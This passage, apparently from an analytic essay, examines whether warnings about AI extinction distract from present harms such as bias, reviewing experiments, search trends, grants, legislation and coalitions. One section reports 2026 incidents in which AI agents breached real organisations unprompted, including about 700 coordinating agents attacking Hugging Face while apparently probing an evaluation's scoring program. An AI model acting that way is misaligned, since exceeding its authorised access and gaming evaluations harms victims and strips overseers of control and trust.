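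Arenas also affect one another. A legislator who calls a hearing on extinction puts AI on the committee's agenda, and a colleague can then ask about hiring software. Campaigners sometimes try to produce such effects. Shaimaa and Bialous suggest that immigrants' poor access to mental health care would get more attention if advocates tied it to the economic cost of untreated illness, which already worries the public.

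Research on global health has found that attention to one issue sometimes displaces attention to others, but not always. Smith, Shiffman and colleagues (2021), in *The rise and fall of global health issues*, used the arenas model to ask whether COVID-19 had displaced HIV, diabetes and Alzheimer's disease. They compared 2019 with 2020 in five arenas, using measures such as aid money, clinical trials and news stories. Attention to COVID-19 rose steeply in all five. Changes in the measures for the other three diseases ranged from a 21% fall to a 41% rise, so the pandemic didn't consistently displace them. But they also cite earlier research that found aid for HIV had displaced aid for malaria in the mid-2000s. Their own study covered only three diseases and a single year, and they warn that COVID-19 might have displaced others. Still, even a pandemic that stopped much of the world's ordinary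 business didn't reliably displace attention to other diseases, which is a reason not to assume that an open letter about extinction displaced concern about bias.

Attention to present harms can also fall without competition from another issue. The economist Downs (1972) described an "issue-attention cycle" in which public alarm about a problem rises and then gives way to boredom, whether or not the problem has improved. The best-known studies of biased face-analysis and health-care software date from 2018 and 2019, so if newspapers wrote less about them in 2024, the reason may be that the studies were old.

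Extinction also may not have taken a large share of the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want more public pressure for AI regulation, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have failed to produce lasting mobilisation. They attribute this partly to people's reluctance to think about death and partly to the lack of any link to their own lives. They say concern rises more when the harm is closer to people's daily lives. If so, the warnings may have impressed ministers and journalists more than voters.

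### What readers do with a headline about extinction

The most direct test of the argument concerns individual readers. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans, and nobody took part twice.

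Three groups of participants each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about the existential risks of AI, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. A fourth group, the control, read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

Participants then rated various outcomes. For "capability", they rated how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised after Study 1 that this question might mix up two things, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely the outcome was within ten years ("likelihood") and how significant it would be if it happened ("impact"). In Study 3 they asked all three questions.

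In every group in Study 3, people thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though existential harms include the end of humanity. This suggests that a ten-point scale is poorly suited to comparing harms of very different sizes.

The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines. The adjusted p-value is roughly the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and without it a few would probably have looked significant by luck.

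| What participants rated | Study and scale | Effect in points | Adjusted p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability, existential risks | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| Capability, existential risks | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| Capability, immediate risks | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
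| Capability, immediate risks | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates of how extinction headlines affect concern about immediate risks are positive, though only one of those six is clearly distinguishable from zero. If the headlines distracted readers from immediate risks, most of the estimates should be negative. Reading about extinction may even make people slightly more worried about AI in general.

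The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the rated impact of immediate harms in Study 2. It narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, but that is not a good reason to ignore it. Study 3 had more participants and found a small rise instead. Judging by its p-value, that estimate has a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so it is consistent with a fall of about 0.2 on the ten-point scale but not with one of 0.42. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British and none in Study 3 were, so both results might be right for different countries. Chance seems the likelier explanation, given how many outcomes Hoes and Gilardi tested.

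The experiments are good evidence that a few minutes of reading about extinction doesn't make people dismiss bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about displacement, for two reasons besides their short duration. First, participants can rate every risk highly, whereas an editor can't put every story on the front page. Hoes and Gilardi did ask people in the earlier studies to rank outcomes, which forces a choice, but the test they report relies on the ratings. Second, the control group read nothing. The distraction argument says that people read about extinction *instead of* discrimination, so the closest comparison would be between the group that read existential headlines and the group that read immediate ones.

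An experiment on readers also can't show what editors, ministers or foundations do. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) count the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leave open whether attention to existential risk affects institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. Hoes was also careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Some readers on the other side of the dispute were less careful. A LessWrong forum post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, reported that Hoes had checked the distraction claim and it "simply is not true".

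### Searches, followers and grants

Evidence about institutions and the wider public is patchier. Erich Grunewald made an early attempt to collect some in late 2023, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) later relied heavily on his work. Grunewald disclosed that he worked in AI governance and was closer to the existential-risk camp. He complained, largely correctly, that people on both sides had asserted their views on distraction without looking at any data.

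He looked at Google searches from January 2022 onwards. Searches for almost any AI topic rose after ChatGPT appeared, so a simple correlation would have been of little use. He assumed that general interest in AI affects both interest in extinction and interest in topics such as algorithmic bias, and adjusted for it. He treated any remaining association as the effect of one on the other. This works only if nothing else affects both, and he accepted that something probably does. For example, a newspaper interview in which Hinton and Gebru disagree would lead readers to search for both topics.

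For most of the topics, he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. Copyright was the clearest exception. When interest in extinction rose by one standard deviation (a measure of its usual variation), interest in copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from about −0.4 to −0.1. But searches for "copyright" are a poor measure of concern about AI, because people look it up for many reasons. Searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1, with an interval that also excluded zero. Searches for Emily Bender rose by 0.4, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's organisation, rose by 0.3.

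These figures may reflect interest in the dispute rather than in present harms. Reporters covering the extinction warnings needed someone who disagreed with them, and Bender was an obvious choice. She became better known, but a reader who looked her up in June 2023 may have wanted to know what she thought of Hinton, not how software treats welfare claimants. The growth in Twitter followers that Grunewald found for Bender, Whittaker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has the same weakness.

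Grants are better evidence, because money a foundation spends on one cause can't go to another. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. It gave Gebru's institute $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three. Neither organisation seems to have lost support from Ford. But foundations often take months to decide, so some of the 2023 grants may have been decided before the extinction warnings reached a mass audience.

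On policy, Grunewald pointed to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the most capable models. He counted the Bletchley summit as some evidence of crowding out, since three of its four roundtables on risk concerned subjects close to extinction, but he thought the order mattered more. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, removing its protections against both kinds of danger.

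Later legislation fits the same pattern. In 2024 Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination (it later postponed the start date), while California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic harm. In the autumn of 2025 he signed one law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models and another on companion chatbots. This record makes it hard to believe that these legislatures could deal with only one kind of AI law, though it doesn't show what they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

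### A critique of each step

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument differently. In their version, talk of extinction has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation.
- It lets AI companies steer public discussion towards the future.
- It leads politicians to legislate for future systems.

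A second premise is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms if it has these effects. For each effect, they ask whether it is real, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Swoboda and colleagues are most convincing when they question whether warnings of extinction caused the effects blamed on them. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this than warnings of doom. Executives dominate policy discussions in many industries, and in tobacco and energy they usually gained that influence by playing risks down. Swoboda and colleagues also cite Biden's order and several Californian laws on deepfakes as evidence that politicians still act on present harms.

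Their case against the claim that companies steer the discussion is weaker. They mention that Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and that whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators. But a company can apologise for an embarrassing product and still prefer to talk to senators about the distant future, and silencing employees might help a company steer the discussion.

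They concede that a company could cause some distraction if its warnings were very abstract and played down current harms, and that the two kinds of risk may compete over particular measures. For instance, removing prejudice from training data may seem urgent to someone worried about bias but useless to someone worried about a system escaping control. They conclude that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported", which is weaker than calling them false.

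The paper's first page lists one of its seven authors, Risto Uuk, as working at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter and is an obvious target of the distraction argument. His affiliation is a reason to check the evidence carefully, but the paper's weak point has little to do with it. Swoboda and colleagues never list limited attention as a premise, although it is central to the version of the argument that Richards and colleagues defend. They reply only briefly that attention and resources aren't always zero-sum, citing Grunewald's analysis as empirical support. They therefore barely address the simpler argument that a ministry with forty officials can't do everything, which doesn't depend on the four effects.

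The philosopher Huw Price leaves a similar gap in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) when he asks why we shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks. We can care about both, but an hour that a minister spends on one is not available for the other.

### Budgets, appointments and remits

The distraction argument is therefore strongest when it is about government priorities rather than public concern. A government could hire biosecurity experts, fund tests for dangerous capabilities and leave bias to an understaffed regulator while voters stayed as worried about discrimination as before. No survey of voters would detect this shift, and most voters would never hear of it.

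News coverage can change what governments do. In a 2007 study of about 5,000 natural disasters, the economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg found that the American government was less likely to send relief when the Olympic Games or other big stories kept a disaster out of the news. The victims needed help just as much, and officials hadn't decided that they mattered less. This is evidence from another field for two of the argument's premises, that one subject can take attention from another and that people can be worse off as a result. But the Olympics and earthquakes are unrelated, whereas extinction and bias are both AI stories, so a story about one may lead an editor to commission a story about the other.

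In 2023 the British government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, and in 2025 the renamed institute gave up work on bias. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law, had received about £17 million a year since 2016. These figures don't show that fear of extinction reduced the commission's funding, because its budget had stopped growing years before ministers took any interest in extinction. The taskforce's money might otherwise have gone to supercomputers or hospitals, or stayed in the Treasury.

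The Bletchley summit raises a similar problem. Its programme had a fixed number of roundtables, so each one on loss of control took a place that could have gone to one on discrimination. But the summit would probably not have happened without the alarm about extinction in 2023, and the British government would not have invited 28 countries to discuss harms from hiring software. Sessions on loss of control could therefore have displaced sessions on present harms even if the summit brought those harms more attention than they would otherwise have had.

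The same complication applies to private money. If Coefficient Giving had spent nothing on AI safety, its $300 million would most likely have gone to its other causes, such as malaria and farm animal welfare. It had never been a large funder of research on discrimination. The people who lost out may have been children in malarial countries. If so, the premise that money for extinction risk was diverted from work on AI's present harms is false for this donor, even though its money was limited and it spent a good deal of it on extinction risk.

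Competition for experts may be the most plausible way that attention to extinction reduces attention to present harms. A government can find new money, but it can't quickly train people who understand both machine learning and public administration. If a safety institute hires five of the eight specialists who might have gone to an equality regulator, the regulator can't replace them by advertising again. There is less sign of displacement in research, where ethics papers kept roughly their share of the main conferences while safety papers multiplied. But a conference can make room for more papers, while a regulator that loses an official to the safety institute is left with a vacancy.

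### Data that would test the reply

Governments and foundations already publish much of the necessary information, or would release it on request. Researchers would need to follow the same institutions for several years before and after the spring of 2023.

| What to record | Result that would suggest displacement | Result that would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Budgets | Spending on AI discrimination falls below its earlier trend where spending on catastrophic risk rises fastest | Both rise together, or the new money comes from outside AI |
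| Appointments | Specialists move from equality and privacy regulators to safety institutes, and their old posts stay empty | Safety institutes recruit mainly from industry and universities |
| Remits | An office loses bias from its duties and no other office gains it | Another office takes on the duty, with staff |
| Enforcement | Regulators open fewer cases about biased AI after losing staff or money | The number of cases holds steady or grows |

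A fall in one of these measures could have causes other than attention to extinction. A government that dislikes regulation may cut work on discrimination, and one that fears a foreign rival may move money to cyber defence. To help separate these causes, researchers could compare countries that opened a safety institute in 2023 or 2024 with countries that had similar discrimination laws but didn't open one, and check whether work on biased AI slowed only in the first group. The comparison would be rough, because governments that open such institutes are probably more interested in AI generally, which would hide some displacement.

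A sudden change in one camp's resources would provide a better test. The collapse of Bankman-Fried's Future Fund in November 2022 removed a large funder of work on extinction for reasons unrelated to AI. If extinction work had been taking staff from ethics projects, those projects should have found it easier to hire in the following months. This is hard to check because ChatGPT came out the same month and changed the job market for everybody. Big news stories unrelated to AI may be more useful. Some warnings about extinction came out on quiet days, and others on days when a war or an election dominated the news. If official work on bias dips after the warnings that received attention, but not after those that went unnoticed, that would be fairly strong evidence that the warnings caused the dip.

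## Coalitions and shared ownership

When a new drug appears on American streets, much the same people argue about it each time. Drug enforcement officials ask for wider powers, politicians who favour tough laws propose another one, clinics offer treatment, and critics of drug policy warn against repeating old mistakes. Best calls such a group a social problems cluster. Its members meet in campaigns about several problems they regard as related, so they can often predict who will support what. A cluster can include opponents, such as the enforcers and their critics.

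Griffiths and Best (2015), in *Social problems clusters as contexts for claimsmaking*, apply the idea to local arguments about student housing. They add that members of a cluster also interpret a new issue in light of different histories. Similarly, when a chatbot encourages a teenager to harm himself, an ethics scholar may see a continuation of the arguments over social media, while an existential-risk advocate may see an early case of a machine that its makers can't control.

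Members of different camps who want to join forces can use frame bridging, a term the sociologist David Snow and his colleagues introduced in 1986 for linking compatible but separate frames. Each frame keeps its name and its own account of the harm, and an argument connects them. In domain expansion, by contrast, the new case becomes part of the old category. A tactical alliance needs only a shared demand. In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle gave the example of the ban on Sunday alcohol sales, which suited both Baptists, who disapproved of drink, and bootleggers, who could sell it while the shops were shut.

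### Whether the two camps form a cluster

In the United States, advocacy groups from both sides of the AI dispute now oppose some of the same legislation. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. Civil rights organisations, child-safety campaigners, state attorneys general from both parties and groups worried about catastrophe all opposed the plan, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it that July. When its supporters tried again in the autumn, many of the same opponents campaigned against it again.

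Some legislators also work on several AI problems. Senator Josh Hawley co-sponsored a bill in October 2025 to keep AI companions away from minors, and Axios reported in September 2026 that he had opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The industry has its own organisations, including Leading the Future, a network of political action committees backed by investors and AI executives. The network claims to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (spring 2026).

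By Best's definition, American AI policy has a cluster that includes both camps. Its members are mostly lobbyists, campaigners and legislators. The two research communities still rarely write papers together, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a safety field in which funders, non-profit researchers and company staff often share offices, friends and former employers. (Coefficient Giving, which funds much of that field, is also Transformer's main funder.) Many ethics researchers take no part in either network, so an alliance between campaigners in Washington may not change the views of researchers at a FAccT conference.

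### Proposals for reconciliation

Scholars were trying to reconcile the two camps years before their dispute was widely known. In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, called them "presentists" and "futurists". *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), by Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone, summarises his view that they disagree quite fundamentally about which issues matter most. Baum wanted to divide the field instead between people who develop AI to benefit society and people who develop it out of intellectual curiosity. Futurists would often have to talk about present systems, because officials and computer scientists find those more interesting, and presentists would have to accept futurists as allies. Baum's division now looks out of date, because the companies racing to build powerful models have commercial motives that fit neither group.

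Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2019 that dividing AI concerns into near-term and long-term was a mistake, because present problems may grow as systems improve and the rules governments adopt now will affect what they can do later. Their proposal would require ethics scholars to stop treating future systems as irrelevant to today's decisions, and existential-risk advocates to stop treating today's harms as minor. Neither side would give up much, but the proposal doesn't help a ministry choose between two projects when it can afford only one.

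In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) asked the camps to cooperate on selected policies without settling their theoretical disagreements. They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing why. Sunstein's examples include people who want to protect endangered species for different reasons. Under this proposal, each camp would keep its beliefs about extinction or discrimination but stop requiring allies to share its reasons. In a summary for *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), Stix and Maas also say that the real disagreements don't divide neatly between a near-term and a long-term camp.

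Häggström agrees that "long-term" is a misleading label, because many experts now expect the decisive developments within years. He asks existential-risk advocates to appeal less in public to the interests of people who might live thousands of years from now, since the danger to everyone alive today is reason enough to act. He asks ethics scholars either to explain why the arguments for extinction risk are wrong or to stop calling discussion of it harmful. He had expected each camp to tell the other to be quiet, but he found that such calls came overwhelmingly from the ethics side.

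His terms are uneven, because existential-risk advocates would change how they present their case, while ethics scholars would withdraw one of their main complaints. He is more persuasive about why the two groups should cooperate. Any two of the ethics, safety and accelerationist camps could ally against the third, and people have proposed all three alliances. At a public debate in June 2023, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and LeCun argued together against Bengio and Tegmark. Häggström, however, regards ethics and safety as natural allies because both want caution. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote in December 2022 that companies don't know how to control their AIs and that until they do, "nobody is getting what they want". That is a good reason to cooperate against racist and dangerous outputs, but it doesn't apply to deliberate misuse, such as a landlord using a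 perfectly controlled model to reject tenants because of their race.

### One audit law, two sets of reasons

Independent audits are a good test of Stix and Maas's proposal because both camps have supported them. Since 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers to have certain hiring software audited for bias. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required outside audits of the developers of the most expensive models. Suppose a state now requires every developer of a large general-purpose model to pay for a yearly audit by an outside body that the developer did not choose.

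An ethics scholar can support the law because companies shouldn't be the only judges of whether their products treat people fairly. An existential-risk advocate can support it because companies in a race have reason to overlook signs of danger. Both can agree that auditors should be independent and have access to the model, and that companies should have to respond to the auditors' findings, though they would probably disagree about most of the details.

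| Detail | What ethics scholars would tend to want | What existential-risk advocates would tend to want |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | After release, where people use the model | During training and before release |
| Subject | Error rates by group, complaints and appeals | Dangerous abilities, deception and resistance to control |
| Auditors | People answerable to those the model affects | Specialists with deep technical access |
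| Publication | Nearly everything | A summary, without details that would help an attacker |
| After a failure | Repair, compensation or an end to that use | No release, and perhaps no further training |

Legislators could write several of these wishes into one law, so the disagreement may not surface until the auditors plan their work. Suppose the auditors have 300 working days of staff time. Properly testing whether the model helps novices with biological weapons takes 200 days, and testing for bias in six common uses takes 50 days per use, or 300 in total. Both would take 500 days, so the auditors must leave something out. Whoever decides what to omit then has more influence over the definition of AI's dangers than the legislators who passed the law.

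New York's experience also shows that a weakly enforced law can satisfy both camps when it passes and still give them very little information. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in the city and found that only 18 had published an audit. Some of the others may have been complying, because employers have a lot of discretion over whether the law covers their software.

### Four alliances

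In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included Hinton and Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The statement's introduction mentions worries including economic obsolescence, lost civil liberties and extinction.

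The statement is mainly an example of frame bridging. Its organisers traced separate worries to one cause, superintelligence, without claiming that unemployment is an existential risk. But the statement offers nothing to someone rejected for a job by today's software. It is also harder for ethics scholars to support than an audit law, because someone who thinks superintelligence is a marketing fantasy can hardly sign a demand to ban it.

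Child-safety campaigners and existential-risk advocates have mostly formed tactical alliances. In the fight over state laws, each group defended the laws it cared about and didn't need a theory connecting its cause to the others. Some existential-risk advocates do connect them, arguing that a company unable to stop its chatbot from encouraging suicide will not be able to control a more capable system. This is frame bridging, but the argument holds only if the harm came from a lack of control. If a company made its chatbot too agreeable because that keeps lonely users on longer, the harm came from the company's goals, since it had enough control over its product.

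Campaigns about jobs and data centres are often discussed together, but their links to extinction differ. Job losses fit the argument for gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as machines replace their labour. Alex McCoy, who organises the left for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that surveillance, lost jobs and data centres are "symptoms" of a group of unaccountable billionaires gathering too much power. This is also frame bridging, but the shared cause is concentrated power instead of misaligned machines. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares met Senator Bernie Sanders, who has long campaigned against billionaires, in February 2026.

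Opposition to data centres is closer to the Baptists and bootleggers. An existential-risk advocate may want fewer data centres so that companies train powerful models more slowly, while the neighbours may object to noise and electricity bills. If a company moves the building 200 miles away and pays for its own power station, it resolves the neighbours' objections but delays training by a few months at most.

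### Encode

Encode is the clearest case of domain expansion among these groups. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, when she was 15, as Encode Justice. It first campaigned against a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithms that estimate a defendant's risk, out of concern that these algorithms could discriminate by race. Voters rejected the measure that November.

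In October 2023 the group published a joint letter with the Future of Life Institute that called for policies on both present harms and emerging threats. In 2024 it co-sponsored SB 1047 with the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, and the next year it co-sponsored SB 53, the narrower law on catastrophic risks that California did adopt. By then it had shortened its name to Encode. It continued to campaign on faked sexual images and children's use of chatbots.

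The 2023 letter was an example of frame bridging, since it listed present and future dangers side by side. Over time, Encode kept its focus on unaccountable AI but widened it from courtroom software to catastrophic risks. Its original explanation of the problem still fits reasonably well, because in each case a powerful institution uses a system that outsiders can't inspect. A critic could argue that Encode dropped "justice" from its work as well as its name, and so replaced its original problem instead of widening it. Encode's continuing work on deepfakes is evidence against this, though a count of its bills and staff devoted to algorithmic bias would be better evidence.

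Encode also moved in the opposite direction from most existential-risk organisations. It had already campaigned successfully on a present harm when it took up catastrophic risk. Best notes that people who learn to campaign on one problem often apply those skills to another, and look at it more critically.

### Whether the safety movement should widen its appeal

Existential-risk advocates disagree about how far to follow such examples. John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, told Transformer that extinction is his main concern but the movement has to "take side roads" through children, jobs and data centres. McCoy argues that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and listen to whichever organised groups appear. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make online videos about AI safety, objects that a small and homogeneous group is trying to solve a problem for everyone, including people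 in India, where he grew up.

Advocates of a broader approach can point to the narrower one's failure to draw crowds. A protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 attracted between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, most of them white men. In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, existential risk came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. The sociologists Jürgen Gerhards and Dieter Rucht, who studied two West German protest campaigns of the late 1980s, also hypothesized that a frame covering more problems can reach more groups, provided that people find the connection between the problems plausible.

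Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks widening the coalition would be a mistake. He worries that a movement that takes up everyone's grievances will drop extinction risk when laws are written, because other demands are more popular and easier to meet. He also thinks the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and vague public support for regulation, and that a badly run mass movement could damage both. Calling for a data centre moratorium might draw a large crowd without leading to good policy.

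Leicht's first worry seems well founded for the tactical alliances and less so for the others. Neighbours have no reason to mention extinction once the data centre has gone elsewhere. A union that accepts the argument about disempowerment would still have reason to support limits on very capable systems after winning better redundancy pay. Whether the newcomers' support lasts therefore depends largely on whether they believe the connecting argument or merely tolerate it.

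Violence has made the question more urgent. On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about existential risk. Transformer suggests that a broad movement would give frightened people an alternative to violence. But the suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages in the online forum of PauseAI, which already organises public protests and which condemned the attack. This one case can't show whether a broad movement would prevent such attacks.

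### What the 2026 breaches changed

In the summer of 2026 AI agents entered the systems of real organisations without anybody having told them to, so people could no longer describe loss of control as a future danger and discrimination as a present one. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a *Brief independent investigation* of the Hugging Face attack that August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's report *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

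These breaches are actual cases of loss of control, with victims who can complain and perhaps sue. Each camp can also explain them in its own terms. Existential-risk advocates had long predicted that systems pursuing an ordinary goal would take unwanted steps to reach it. Ethics scholars had long said that companies release and test systems carelessly and leave other people to suffer the harm. Gebru and Torres's complaint that nobody can properly test a system with no defined purpose fits the case quite well. However, the victims were technology companies and other organisations rather than the people ethics scholars usually defend.

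The breaches bear more directly on a narrower disagreement about whether people can control AI. Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that their beliefs tended to fall into two groups. On one view, AI is a controllable tool, catastrophic risks are overstated, and people can always switch off a system that misbehaves. On the other, advanced AI will act as an agent and develop a drive to preserve itself. About 35% of respondents agreed that people can always turn AIs off. Average agreement, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 2.93 among academics and 1.29 among safety researchers.

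Only about ten of Field's respondents were safety researchers, and roughly 90% of the people he emailed did not reply. He also asked nothing about bias, so the two views he describes can't be matched to the two camps. Some ethics scholars have nevertheless shared the confidence in the off switch, as Whittaker did in 2023. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI says it found only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. An off switch is of limited use while a company doesn't know it needs to use it. Still, OpenAI then contained the agents, and they had not resisted being turned off.

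It is unclear how the best-known ethics scholars have responded to the breaches. Whittaker, Gebru or Bender could treat the breaches as corporate negligence, consistent with their earlier statements, without changing their minds about superintelligence. It would be more telling if an ethics scholar revised an earlier claim that such behaviour was imaginary, or if an existential-risk advocate started asking who compensates the victims.

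### Companies and governments as owners

While the two camps argued, companies and governments gained more say over both camps' subjects. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion*. On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary White House accord on "Super Intelligence" that no court can enforce. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

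In Gusfield's terms, the companies have accepted some political responsibility for the problem while keeping much of its ownership. They will pay for checks, but the published descriptions of the accord leave open who decides what the auditors look for. The same gap affects the embedded evaluators. They could learn about a dangerous training run long before the public does, which is a real improvement, but their value will depend on whether they can publish a finding when the company objects. A former OpenAI employee anonymously told Transformer that the company's reviewers set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its drawbacks. This is only one account, but it is a reason to settle publication rights in advance.

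The accord's title shows how little control existential-risk advocates have over their own vocabulary. Bostrom made "superintelligence" famous as the name of a danger, but the president who put the word in the accord's title vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. A government can adopt a camp's word without adopting its framing of the problem, and when one does, the fifth sign of ownership, that officials use one's categories, is misleading.

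The companies and the White House share ownership of the problem with other parties. Each can define some part of AI's dangers, and there is no settled way to decide between them. Evaluators with roots in the existential-risk community investigated the Hugging Face attack, and their account influenced how the public understood it. In September an official of the Federal Trade Commission, which normally protects consumers and competition, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. State laws on hiring and chatbots also remain outside the accord.

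### What 272 experts feared most

A large survey suggests that specialists don't share one ranking of risks that could settle the matter for them. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks between September and November 2025, before the breaches. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. At the end, each expert chose the three risks that worried them most over the next five years.

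| Risk | Share of experts who put it in their top three |
| --- | --- |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Centralised power | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of a shared reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have received about 12.5%. Even the most frequently chosen risk received only a little more than twice that. The list includes subjects from both camps, but the totals can't show whether individual experts worry about both kinds of danger, because two hostile groups, each voting only for its own subjects, could produce the same results. Determining whether the camps are converging would require data on which risks each expert chose together.

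The experts also estimated how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe by 2030. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance if companies and governments carried on as usual. Even with sensible precautions, they gave every risk at least a 5% chance, including the three concerned with discrimination and toxic content. Saeri and colleagues point out that AI risk specialists may be more worried than other experts and less accurate than practised forecasters. Each expert also estimated severity only for risks in their own area, where they might be especially alarmed.

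The definition of catastrophe probably matters as much. It could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to rights or democracy. American regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which would make a million deaths at least a hundred times as bad as the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent. This is the catastrophe frame at its widest, covering bias, unemployment and bioweapons, so both camps can find their concerns in it. But knowing that all 24 risks qualify does little to help a minister choose between them.

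The experts agreed more about who should act. For most of the risks, they put the main responsibility on the developers of general-purpose models and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the public the most vulnerable and gave them at most moderate responsibility. One expert wrote that affected people lack the power to reduce the risks, and that making them responsible would misplace the blame. That is a sensible way to assign responsibility but a poor way to assign ownership, because people who can't reduce a risk should still have a say in how it is defined.
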